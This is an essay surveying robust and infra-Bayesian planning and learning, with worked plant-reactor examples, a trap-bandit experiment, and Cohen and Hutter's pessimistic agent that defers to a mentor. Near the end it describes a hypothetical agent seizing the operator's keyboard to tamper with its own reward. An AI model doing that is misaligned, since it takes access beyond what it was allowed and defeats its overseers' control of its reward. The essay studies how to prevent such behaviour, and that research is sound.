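Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, address over-caution by looking for the policy whose greatest regret is smallest, and they derive a Bellman equation for a policy's regret. In the plant, the greatest regret is about 64 for always running hot, when q is 0.02, and 600 for always running steady, when q is 0. Between these two policies, minimising the greatest regret means running hot, even though that could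 close the plant after 50 days on average. This corrects over-caution if the rewards fully count the harm of a burst, but otherwise it brings back the original danger.

### Rectangularity and its price

Researchers often describe the worst case as the move of an imagined opponent called nature. A set of models is (s, a)-rectangular if it contains every combination of the distributions allowed for each state-action pair, so nature's choice for one pair never limits its choices for the others. The robust Bellman equation relies on this independence because it takes a separate minimum for each pair.

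Without such an assumption, planning becomes intractable. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that for arbitrary sets of models, even approximating the worst-case cost of a single given policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in general, only rectangular sets allow planning by an equation of this kind. The textbook-style introduction *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) arrives at the same class of sets by requiring that, for any rewards and discount factor, some fixed policy be optimal from every starting state.

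A rectangular set leads to over-caution because it can't represent a limit on how many things will go wrong. Suppose a production line has ten stages, each with its own valve. Running a stage hot earns 10 if its valve is sound and −30 if it is defective, while running it steady earns 4 either way. Inspectors are sure that at most one valve is defective. Running every stage hot then earns at least 60, compared with 40 for running every stage steady.

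A rectangular set that allows each valve to be defective must also allow all ten to be defective together. Its worst case for running hot is −300, so the agent runs steady. The agent gives up 20 points of guaranteed reward to guard against a combination of faults that the inspectors have ruled out. Designers could express what the inspectors know with a single limit on the model's total departure from an estimate. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a shared budget of this kind as its example of a set that isn't rectangular.

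A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately in each state but allows limits that link the actions within a state. Suppose an operator has to send fluid through one of two pipes, exactly one of which is blocked. The open pipe earns 10 and the blocked pipe earns 0. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, each pipe has a worst case of 0, but s-rectangularity makes nature leave one pipe open, so an operator who tosses a fair coin can expect 5. *Efficient Algorithms* points out that such a problem may have only randomised optimal policies. S-rectangularity doesn't help with the ten-stage line, where the limit links different states.

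Whether nature can change its choice over time matters less. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) distinguishes between requiring nature to keep one distribution for each state and action and letting it choose again at every visit. Iyengar showed that the optimal worst-case value is the same in both cases if the set is (s, a)-rectangular. The extra caution in the ten-stage line therefore comes from treating faults in different places as unrelated, and assuming that each fault is permanent would not remove it.

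### Abandoning a plan after an observation

An agent that instead keeps a more precise, non-rectangular set can choose the best plan, observe something the plan allowed for, and then fail to follow the plan.

Suppose the plant gets its raw material from one of two suppliers, and the software has no basis for assigning a probability to either. Each delivery is either concentrated or dilute. The software chooses between bold and steady only when the delivery is concentrated.

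| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a concentrated delivery | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reward for bold, if concentrated | 10 | 0 |
| Reward for steady, if concentrated | 4 | 3 |
| Reward if dilute | 2 | 8 |

Before the delivery arrives, a plan to run bold on concentrated material is worth 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 2 = 6 with supplier A and 0.1 · 0 + 0.9 · 8 = 7.2 with supplier B. A plan to run steady is worth 3 with A and 7.5 with B. The worst values are 6 for bold and 3 for steady, so the software plans to run bold.

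Then a concentrated delivery arrives. The obvious update conditions each model on this observation and takes the worst case again. Bold is now worth 10 with A and 0 with B, and steady is worth 4 with A and 3 with B. The software switches to steady, although its original calculation already included the possibility of this delivery. If it always updates this way, it follows the plan it rejected at the start, and its guaranteed value falls from 6 to 3.

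Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, explained the cause in an interview with the podcast AXRP. A worst-case plan hedges across the agent's possible observations. In the example, supplier B's good dilute deliveries make up for bold's poor result. After the observation, the software leaves out the dilute deliveries and evaluates the case of supplier B by bold's result alone.

An expected-value maximiser with a single prior doesn't have this problem. If it considers the suppliers equally likely at the start, it prefers bold both before and after the delivery arrives.

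A rectangular set would also make the software consistent, but by making it more cautious from the start. The worst case could then combine supplier A's poor dilute deliveries with supplier B's poor concentrated ones, in whatever proportion gives the lowest value. Bold would have a worst value of 1 and steady 2.1, so the software would plan to run steady and keep to that plan. With the real suppliers, however, steady guarantees only 3, half of what bold guarantees.

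### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to let an agent learn about a world that none of its models fully describes. Bayesian learning has its best guarantees when the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called realizability. Kosoy told AXRP that an agent's hypotheses must be simpler than the agent, because it has to be able to compute with them. If all its hypotheses are this simple, the agent is wrongly certain that the world is too.

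Even two learners in a small game can run into this difficulty. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it. If Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's may have to be outside it, and then Alice's assumption about Bob is false.

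An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the world. Kosoy's simplest example is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero and the others could be anything. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit this description. Such a set is called a credal set if it is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the more practical example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but the robot can describe people's behaviour only with a set of distributions.

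An infra-Bayesian agent combines two kinds of uncertainty. It has an ordinary prior over hypotheses, with a weight w(h) for each hypothesis h, and Knightian uncertainty over the distributions inside each one. The value of a policy is

Σ w(h) · min E_P[U],

where the sum is over hypotheses, the minimum is over distributions P in h, and U is the agent's utility. If every hypothesis contains a single distribution, this is expected-value maximisation. If there is only one hypothesis, it is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

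The same approach extends to states and transitions. *Crisp Supra Decision Processes* replaces each transition distribution with a credal set, which gives the infra-Bayesian counterpart of a robust Markov decision process. The paper's toy example describes a population of tigers only as locally extinct or extant. An agent can use coarse states like these without modelling the detailed dynamics and still have a guarantee about its performance in the full process. In a robust Markov decision process, the designers normally supply the set in advance, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent can start with many candidate sets and learn which describe the world.

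### An update that remembers other branches

To stay consistent with its plan, the agent needs to keep information that ordinary conditioning discards. Kosoy and Appel replace each probability distribution with an affine measure, a pair (m, b). The measure m works like a probability distribution, except that its total need not be 1. After an observation, its total is that observation's probability under the model. The offset b is the expected utility, under the model, from the branches the observation has ruled out. An action's score under the pair is b plus the action's expected utility under m.

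With the two suppliers, the update after a concentrated delivery works as follows:

| Model | Total of m | Offset b | Score of bold | Score of steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 0.5 | 0.5 · 2 = 1 | 0.5 · 10 + 1 = 6 | 0.5 · 4 + 1 = 3 |
| Supplier B | 0.1 | 0.9 · 8 = 7.2 | 0.1 · 0 + 7.2 = 7.2 | 0.1 · 3 + 7.2 = 7.5 |
| Worst case | | | 6 | 3 |

These are the scores from before the delivery, so the software keeps to its plan. The full update also rescales the scores without changing their order.

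The agent needs the offset as well as the scaling. Without the offsets, bold would score 5 with A and 0 with B, while steady would score 2 with A and 0.3 with B. The software would pick steady, because supplier B would determine the worst case for both actions. That would be unreasonable, since the delivery was much less likely to come from B.

The offset also makes the agent's beliefs depend on its goals. To calculate b, the agent has to know how much it values the branches that didn't happen and what it would have done in them. The update also doesn't make the agent more cautious. In this example, the agent keeps its decision to run bold, which ordinary conditioning would have reversed.

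Whether an agent should care about ruled-out branches is debatable. Kosoy's example on AXRP is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A being that can reliably predict the agent's behaviour tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent a million dollars, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. A policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average. An infra-Bayesian agent pays, but an agent that sees heads and considers only what can still happen will refuse, even though it would have committed to paying before the toss if it could.

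A critic can fairly reply that, once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100. The case for paying is strongest for designers, who choose a policy before anyone tosses the coin and want the agent to follow it. They have the same reason to want a plant controller that follows its plan to the end.

### What the learning guarantees cover

Kosoy and her co-authors have proved their main learning results for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms and observes the outcome. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), each arm has a fixed credal set of outcome distributions, and the agent doesn't know this set. In every round, the agent picks an arm and nature picks any distribution from that arm's set. Nature can base its choice on everything that has happened so far.

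The regret in these results isn't the regret used so far, which compares an agent with the best policy for the true environment. Let h* be the true hypothesis and V* the highest value the agent could guarantee in each round if it knew h*:

V* = max min E_P[r], with the maximum over arms x and the minimum over P in h*(x).

The regret after T rounds is T · V* minus the expected total reward.

A guarantee of low regret by the new measure doesn't rule out large losses from over-caution. Suppose the true hypothesis for the original plant allows both benign and hazardous valves, so V* is 3, the worst value of steady. If the valves are in fact benign and the software runs steady for 1,000 rounds, it earns 4,000. Its regret is −1,000 by the new measure but 6,000 compared with always running bold.

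More specific hypotheses can reduce those losses. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true together, and that an agent with low regret against all of them earns about as much reward as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the software also has a hypothesis that allows only benign valves, and the valves do behave benignly, its average reward must approach 10, which requires it to run bold almost all the time.

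Appel and Kosoy compare the agent with the guaranteed value rather than with the best action in hindsight, the usual standard when an opponent can change the environment. They do so because, for some robust Markov decision processes, every learner's regret against the best action in hindsight is exponential in the length of an episode. Using the guaranteed value avoids this result, but it is a less demanding standard.

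Kosoy's 2024 algorithm handles problems in which outcomes depend roughly linearly on arms. Its regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Appel and Kosoy give a more general theory of which hypothesis classes an agent can learn with regret that grows as some power of T below 1. For robust linear bandits, they keep the √T rate and reduce the regret's dependence on the dimension Z of the class from Z² to Z.

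They also cover robust reinforcement learning in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound after T episodes is

H · √(S³AT), compared with an earlier bound of H² · (SAT²)^(1/3).

The new bound is lower once T exceeds about S⁷A/H⁶. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this takes about 5,000 episodes. However, their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a √T rate in this setting.

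Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for a restricted class of bandits. They assume that arms and outcomes lie in Euclidean balls, that the reward is linear, and that each hypothesis sets linear constraints linking the arm to the average outcome. They also assume that these constraints are not almost tangent to the ball of outcomes. The algorithm's regret over T rounds is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on √T here, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. Several small generalisations of the class make the problem NP-hard, so the result may be close to the limit of what an agent can learn efficiently.

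Kosoy and Pathak use a simpler learner as a warm-up. It plays one arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. It also keeps an ellipsoid of possible pairs of an arm and an average outcome, and enlarges the ellipsoid to include any new average that falls outside it. For the next block, it picks an arm that has no outcome in the ellipsoid yet, if there is one. Otherwise it picks the arm whose worst outcome in the ellipsoid is best. Its regret over T rounds is of order n + T/√n, which is T^(2/3) when n is about T^(2/3).

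The ellipsoid starts small, so the learner considers few bad outcomes until it has seen evidence of them. It plans for the worst outcome within the ellipsoid but is optimistic about the ellipsoid's size. This helps it learn efficiently but is a poor way to avoid a rare disaster, because the learner in the plant would run the reactor hot to find out what happens.

The regret bounds allow for such experiments. Kosoy and Pathak's bound has a hidden factor that grows with the range of rewards, which is 1,010 in the original plant. Even if the factor were no larger than that range, the permitted regret after 10,000 rounds would be 101,000, enough for about 100 disasters. The bounds also assume that the agent has the same arms and the same possible rewards in every round, or that each episode starts afresh. These assumptions fail if one burst valve closes the plant for good, and the agent then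 learns from its mistake too late. The theorems show that an agent can learn to obtain the rewards that a partly understood world guarantees, but protection against traps has to come from elsewhere, such as a prior that already gives enough weight to hazardous hypotheses, as in the trap experiment by Aryal and colleagues.

### Planning for a meteor

Any worst-case rule invites the objection that it seems to require an agent to plan for catastrophes it can't prevent, such as a meteor destroying the plant tomorrow, and nobody should organise their life around those.

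If the catastrophe is the same whatever the agent does, an infra-Bayesian agent ignores it. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of 0.05 gives every action a value of −1000. This lowers every score by 50 points, so the agent chooses according to its other hypotheses. Under Wald's rule, such a hypothesis would leave all the actions tied.

A catastrophe that still leaves a small choice is a harder case. If a meteor were about to hit, people might prefer to spend their last day saying goodbye. Suppose a normal day of work is worth 10 without a meteor and −1000 with one, while a day of farewells is worth 0 and −999 respectively. An agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the meteor compares only the worst cases, −1000 and −999, so it spends every day on farewells.

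The infra-Bayesian reply is that an agent should assume the worst only within each hypothesis. Let one hypothesis rule the meteor out, and let another, with a weight of w, leave it open. The scores are

work: 10 · (1 − w) − 1000w

farewells: −999w.

The agent works unless w is above 10/11 (about 0.91). When w is 0.05, the meteor hypothesis adds 0.05 points in favor of farewells, while the ordinary hypothesis adds 9.5 points in favor of work. A small precaution, such as phoning one's parents that evening, could still be worthwhile.

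The reply succeeds, but the agent needs a justified weight for the hypothesis that rules out the meteor, just as an agent that uses a range of probabilities needs a defensible limit. Extreme stakes also remain a problem, as they do for an expected-value maximiser, because a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million can still determine the choice if two actions differ enough in value under that hypothesis.

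Another objection is that what the agent doesn't understand won't always turn out badly. Assuming that it will is often a reasonable approximation, because valuable things tend to be orderly and most random changes damage them. But some situations are worse than disorder. A minefield left over from a war is worse than a plain wasteland, and a student whose method gets 10% on a test with five options per question would do better by guessing. In such cases, an intervention that the agent doesn't fully understand is more likely to help than to harm.

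Suppose a runaway reaction has started in the plant, and the result will be −1000 if the software does nothing. Flooding the reactor with coolant would give a result somewhere between −1010 and −50. If the software has no other information, the worst-case rule makes it do nothing, because −1000 is better than −1010, even though flooding could limit the loss to 50.

An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid this if it has a more informative hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis gives the coolant at least a 30% chance of limiting the loss to 50. The worst value of flooding under this hypothesis is 0.3 · (−50) + 0.7 · (−1010) = −722. The software will then flood the reactor if this hypothesis has a weight above about 3.5%, even if the remaining weight is on the hypothesis that allows anything from −1010 to −50. If no hypothesis gives the coolant a minimum chance of working, the software still does nothing.

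## A direct test with hidden traps

Aryal and colleagues built a small proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent and compared it with ordinary Bayesian agents. In one experiment, the more rewarding of two options may hide a rare disaster. The experiment tests whether a worst-case rule protects an agent better than a prior that may be badly wrong.

### The trap bandit

The experiment uses a bandit with two arms. At the start of each run, a random draw gives one arm a 0.7 chance of yielding a reward of 1 on each pull and the other a 0.3 chance. A second draw makes the world safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm is also a trap, with a small chance of losing 1000 on each pull. The agents' hypotheses include all these possibilities, but they don't know which arm is which or whether the world is risky.

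The reported regrets imply that the trap has a probability of 0.01 and that each run lasts 100 pulls. The trapped arm then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.01 · 1000 = −9.3 per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's, and the regrets in mostly risky worlds reach a ceiling of 960. In a safe world, the worse arm earns 0.4 less per pull than the better one, so the ceiling is 40.

The Bayesian agents start with a prior probability that the world is risky. One version is greedy and always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward. Another uses Thompson sampling: it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and pulls the best arm under that hypothesis. The infra-Bayesian agent is also greedy and has the same ordinary prior about which arm is better, but it has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, so it values each arm by the worse of the two cases.

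| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior belief in a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.045 | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.045 | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.080 | 38.4 | 115.2 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.645 | 624.0 | 960.0 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 580.8 | 950.4 |
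| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

In mostly risky worlds, the worst-case rule protected the agent much better than a badly wrong prior did. A greedy Bayesian that believes only 1% of worlds are risky expects 0.6 per pull from the trapped arm and 0.3 from the other, so it keeps pulling the trapped arm until it first loses 1000. That loss proves that the world is risky and shows which arm is the trap, so the agent switches. Its median regret is equivalent to 65 pulls of the trapped arm.

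The greedy Bayesian with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. An agent that is 99% sure the world is risky ranks the arms in the same order by expected value as by worst case. Thompson sampling with the same correct prior had a higher catastrophe rate, because the agent sometimes acts on a hypothesis it considers less likely.

The infra-Bayesian agent still had some disasters because it had to find out which arm was the trap. Suppose its first pull succeeds and pays 1. The probability that this arm is the better one rises from 0.5 to 0.7. In a risky world the better arm is the dangerous one, so the agent switches to the other arm. Its median regret of 9.6 is equivalent to one pull of the trap, but in about one run in twenty it pulled the trap more than 13 times.

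### The cost in safe worlds

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100. Over a run, the worse arm earns 30 on average and the better arm earns 70, so the agent gave up more than half of the available reward. It also had no way to discover its mistake, because the worse arm behaves the same in safe and risky worlds and pulling it gives no evidence about which kind the agent is in.

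In return, the catastrophe rate was 0.000 instead of 0.015, which is weak evidence of a benefit in these worlds. All the reported rates are multiples of 0.005, which fits 200 runs per condition, so a rate of 0.015 would mean three runs. An agent that always pulled the better arm would have a disaster in about 63% of risky worlds. Only 1% of worlds are risky, so its expected catastrophe rate is about 0.6%, or roughly one run in 200.

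The table also leaves out the opposite mistake, a Bayesian agent that believes 99% of worlds are risky when only 1% are. That agent would be just as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent and would lose just as much. In this problem, an infra-Bayesian agent behaves like a greedy Bayesian agent with a high prior probability of danger. Its advantage is that its designers don't have to choose that probability, but they must include the risky worlds among its hypotheses.

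Designers can also keep the Bayesian rule and choose a pessimistic prior. Buening et al., in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, find that policies based on the worst-case prior are more robust than policies based on a uniform prior. In the trap bandit, a uniform prior would already make the agent cautious, because it would consider safe and risky worlds equally likely and expect −4.3 per pull from the trapped arm.

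### The interval bandit

Aryal and colleagues' main experiment on Knightian uncertainty uses two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0, with no disasters. The first arm's probability of giving 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process sets both probabilities again before every pull, so past results don't help predict the next one.

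The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one pair of chances at a corner of the allowed range. Some of these agents pull the first arm, which can average as little as 0.3. The greatest regret per pull is 0.5 for the first arm and 0.3 for the second, so the infra-Bayesian agent also has lower worst-case regret than those agents.

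But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm. The lowest, middle and highest chances are all 0.1 higher for that arm, so maximin, a uniform prior and Hurwicz's rule all choose it. Only Bayesians with an unhelpful prior do worse in this comparison. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can act without choosing a prior, but not that such an agent acts better than a sensible Bayesian.

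A small change to the ranges would make the rules choose different arms. If the first arm's chance of reward ran from 0.3 to 0.9 and the second's from 0.4 to 0.6, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would pull the first arm, expecting 0.6 instead of 0.5. The infra-Bayesian agent would still pull the second. Its guaranteed expected reward would be higher (0.4 against 0.3), but so would its maximum regret (0.5 against 0.3). Whether the worst-case rule looked better would depend on which of these measures the researchers used.

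The agent also never moves to the first arm, no matter how often that arm does better. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that a hostile process could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its chance of giving a reward once the agent chose it. If nothing is manipulating the arms, this behaviour is overcautious and can lose up to 0.3 on every pull indefinitely.

### When caution pays

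Suppose an agent in the trap bandit knows which arm is better and only has to decide whether to pull it. Let α be the share of risky worlds. Over 100 pulls, the expected regrets are

always the better arm: 960α

always the worse arm: 40(1 − α).

The two arms have equal expected reward when α, the share of risky worlds, is 0.04. Above that, always pulling the worse arm has the higher expected reward. When α is 0.01, it averages 30 points less per run than the better arm, because its expected regret is 39.6 rather than 9.6.

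The figure of 4% assumes that the agent sticks to one arm. An agent can instead pull the better arm until the first disaster and then switch. In a risky world, it would pull the trap about 63 times on average, for a regret of about 609. Caution would then be worthwhile only if more than about 6% of worlds were risky. This strategy is useless if the first disaster is irreversible.

The break-even share also depends on how bad the disaster is. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000, always avoiding the trap would be the better choice whenever more than 0.4% of worlds were risky.

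### The size of penalty needed

Aryal and colleagues did not test a penalised agent, but the same figures show how large a penalty would have to be. Suppose designers add an extra penalty K to every catastrophe. A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm is better, and believes that a share α of worlds is risky, expects

0.7 − 0.01α · (1000 + K)

from the better arm and 0.3 from the worse one. It avoids the trap if K is above 40/α − 1000. The designers could also charge the agent for each pull of the better arm, whether or not a catastrophe follows. That charge needs to be above 0.4 − 10α.

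| Belief in a risky world | Extra penalty on each catastrophe | Penalty on each pull of the better arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none needed | none needed |
| 0.01 | 3,000 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 39,000 | 0.39 |
| 0.000001 | about 40 million | about 0.40 |
| 0 | no penalty is enough | 0.40 |

The figures in the table are break-even points, so the penalty has to be slightly larger than those figures. An agent with a large enough penalty would make the same choices as the infra-Bayesian agent, including in safe worlds, where both would give up 40 points per run.

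The less likely an agent thinks a catastrophe is, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. If the designers set K at 3,100 because they expect the agent to put the share of risky worlds at 1%, an agent that puts it at 0.1% will still pull the trap. A constraint on the believed probability of disaster, such as the plant's cap of 0.0005, has the same weakness.

Designers could choose an enormous penalty. In this bandit, that would do no further harm because the worse arm can never cause a catastrophe, but most real alternatives are not that safe. Suppose the agent could also refuse to pull either arm, for a reward of 0. With a penalty of 40 million, it would refuse if it thought each pull of the worse arm had more than about a 7.5 in a billion chance of causing the same catastrophe. A worst-case rule can also be over-cautious here if its set of hypotheses includes one in which the worse arm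 is dangerous.

The penalty per pull is small and barely depends on the agent's belief, but the designers need to know which arm to penalize. In the experiment, each arm is equally likely to be the better one. Suppose an agent believes 5% of worlds are risky. It expects 0.2 from the better arm and 0.3 from the worse one, so it pulls the worse arm and avoids the trap without any penalty. If the designers mistakenly penalize the worse arm by 0.31, the agent will choose the trap instead.

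*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes changing the agent's beliefs instead of its reward. Its Bayesian agent believes that rewards far worse than any in its real environment are possible. The rewards it receives are therefore near the top of the range it considers possible, which gives it a reason to avoid unprecedented actions. The arithmetic is similar to a catastrophe penalty's. An agent that assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a risky world would avoid the trap if it believed the trap would cause a loss of more than 40 million. But the designers don't have to identify the dangerous action beforehand, because the imagined losses apply to unfamiliar actions in general.

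### Penalties for agents that learn by trial

These calculations assume an agent that can anticipate the trap. Many learning agents have no model that predicts it and discover the penalty only by incurring it. *Trial without Error* (2017) compared agents that a human overseer blocked from catastrophic actions with agents that only received large negative rewards for them. The penalty alone could not eliminate catastrophes, because the agents had to try the catastrophic actions to learn that they were bad.

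The size of the penalty also affects how well such agents learn. *ROSARL* (2023) varied the penalty for entering lava in a small grid world from 0 to −5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, while large ones slowed learning. An agent that was more likely to slip needed a larger penalty to stay safe.

A very large penalty can stop an agent from doing anything useful. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), agents received 10 for reaching a goal and −1000 for stepping into lava. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, usually learned not to move, although it found the best policy in some runs. ShieldPPO keeps a record of catastrophic actions so that the agent doesn't repeat them. In one comparison, it found the best policy after 30,000 steps on average, while every other algorithm ended up not moving.

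*Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) comes closer to testing worst-case rules and penalties together. It uses a robust learning algorithm in three environments that multiply negative rewards by 1, 5 and 10, because robustness is expected to help most when mistakes lose much more reward than successes gain. But the multiplier changes the environment in which the agent is judged. A direct comparison would keep the real losses fixed and give one agent a penalty and another a worst-case rule. No test of this kind with hidden traps appears to have been published yet, nor does any independent replication of the trap bandit.

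### Small problems and recoverable disasters

RLC's *Finding the Frame*, an August 2026 workshop on the conceptual foundations of reinforcement learning, accepted Aryal and colleagues' paper. A workshop suits the paper's modest aims. The agent handles only finite outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and its problems have no states, so a choice never affects which choices are available later. In another experiment, the researchers removed the Knightian uncertainty, and the code exactly reproduced an ordinary Bayesian agent's behaviour. This is good evidence that the code works as intended in that special case, but not that the method would work in a complicated environment.

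The trap bandit also favors the infra-Bayesian agent, because one of the agent's hypotheses describes the trap correctly. A harder test would include a danger that the agent's hypotheses only partly describe. Theory doesn't yet establish how well the agent would do on such a test. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees that researchers can currently prove for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", but says the theory may still bring them closer to an answer.

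The agents can also survive a disaster and learn from it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a harsher problem, in which an agent acts or abstains in each new case and the possible losses have no limit. It proves that, for some rewards, any algorithm that always acts in the first case has infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms make this mistake because they begin by trying every arm. If all the cases are very unfamiliar, the agent can't explore safely, and its best strategy is to abstain every time.

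The infra-Bayesian agent in the trap bandit cannot abstain and pulls its first arm at random, so in a risky world it has a one-half chance of pulling the trap on that turn. Aryal and colleagues list problems with many steps among their next goals. In such problems, a single disaster could end the run, and an agent might need help from someone who already knows which arm is safe.

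## An agent that trusts only its worst plausible world-model

Cohen and Hutter's agent assumes the worst case among the world-models it finds most plausible, and it can hand any decision to a mentor.

### Ranking the models

At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability. It adds them to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β between 0 and 1. It then scores each policy by its lowest value in any model in the set, which Cohen and Hutter call the pessimistic value, and picks the policy with the highest score. The designers choose β, and a higher β makes the agent more pessimistic.

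Suppose the plant software gives the benign model a probability of 0.999 and the hazardous model 0.001. If β is 0.99, the set needs only the benign model, so the software runs the reactor hot. If β is 0.999 or higher, the set must also include the hazardous model, so the software runs the reactor at the usual temperature.

A model gets into the set on its probability alone, however large the loss it predicts. If a burst valve lost the agent 10 million points instead of 1,000, an expected-value maximiser with the same beliefs would choose steady, but the agent with a β of 0.99 would still choose bold. Designers who worry about improbable disasters therefore have to set β very high.

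### When the mentor takes over

An agent that assumes the worst about unfamiliar actions won't try them, so it won't learn which are safe. The mentor tries them instead. Cohen and Hutter assume only that the mentor's policy belongs to a countable set of policies the agent considers possible. The agent learns about this policy from the steps where the mentor acted.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its current beliefs. It calculates X, the value of that mentor's policy in that world, and compares it with Y, its own best pessimistic value. It defers if

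X > Y + Z,

where Z is a positive random number. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 here, so X and Y do too. If X is 0.9, Y is 0.3 and Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with a probability of 30%. It also defers whenever Y is 0, which means that every policy open to it might earn nothing at all.

Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance, both with probability 1. As time goes on, the value of the pessimistic policy becomes at least as high as the mentor's:

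lim inf [V(pessimistic policy) − V(mentor)] ≥ 0.

The probability of deferring also tends to 0. The proof relies on each model either coming to predict the agent's experiences correctly or losing all its posterior probability. If the mentor could still do much better, the agent would keep deferring often enough to see the results, and its pessimistic value for the mentor's behaviour would rise until it matched the mentor's actual performance.

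Both results apply to the distant future, and Cohen and Hutter don't say how soon they begin to hold. The first also compares the agent's policy with the mentor's from the same point in the agent's history. If the agent has already closed the plant for good, the mentor can't earn anything either, so the agent does no worse and satisfies the theorem, which means that safety has to be proved separately.

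### Events without a precedent

Cohen and Hutter define an event E as a set of histories that each end with an action. E happens when the agent's history, including the action just chosen, belongs to this set. Running the reactor hot is an example of an event.

Their main safety theorem applies to any event that a program can detect within certain limits on time and memory. With a probability of at least

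1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time. If E ever happens, the mentor chose the action that set the precedent. Here μ is the true environment, w(μ) is its prior probability, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on E.

The proof uses an altered copy of the true environment, μ_E, which makes the same predictions as the original until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. The constant c_E is the copy's prior probability divided by the true environment's. Because the two models make the same predictions until E happens, the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays at c_E until then.

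Suppose the copy's current probability is greater than 1 − β. The models outside the agent's set have a total probability below 1 − β, so the copy must be inside it. Any policy that causes E at once therefore has a pessimistic value of 0. If another policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers that one. If none does, it defers to the mentor, so in both cases the agent doesn't cause E itself.

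This can fail only if misleading observations lower the probability of the truth so far that the copy drops out of the set. The chance that the truth's probability ever falls to 1/k of its prior is at most 1/k. Setting k to c_E · w(μ)/(1 − β) gives the bound in the theorem.

The copy protects the agent against two faults that defeat a worst-case rule with a short list of models. In the copy, reward stops after the first hot run without any reason given, so the software doesn't need a model in which the valves are defective. The method also works if the proxy reward counts only output, because the copy's reward stops whatever the real reward would do. The agent also has no incentive to plan for E as a means to something else, because a plan that passes through E earns no reward in the copy from then on.

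Cohen and Hutter add an informal argument about agents that tamper with their own reward. Suppose an operator types in the reward at a keyboard. The agent might believe that its reward depends on the operator's satisfaction or on the keys pressed. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is true. If a pessimistic agent has both models in its set, it values seizing the keyboard no more highly than it would under the satisfaction model alone, which is presumably not much. They stress that this argument is not conclusive.

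### How pessimistic the agent must be

Suppose the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, the truth has a prior probability of 0.5, and c_E is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. They then need

1 − β = 0.01 × 0.5 × 2⁻²⁰,

which is about 5 in a billion. The agent has to take seriously every model with a probability above that.

If the prior halves a model's probability for each extra bit in its program, a c_E of 2⁻²⁰ means that it takes 20 more bits to write the copy than to write the truth. That is very little room in which to describe an event. Longer descriptions soon require extreme settings:

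| Extra bits needed to describe E | Largest 1 − β for a 1% chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 in a million |
| 20 | 5 in a billion |
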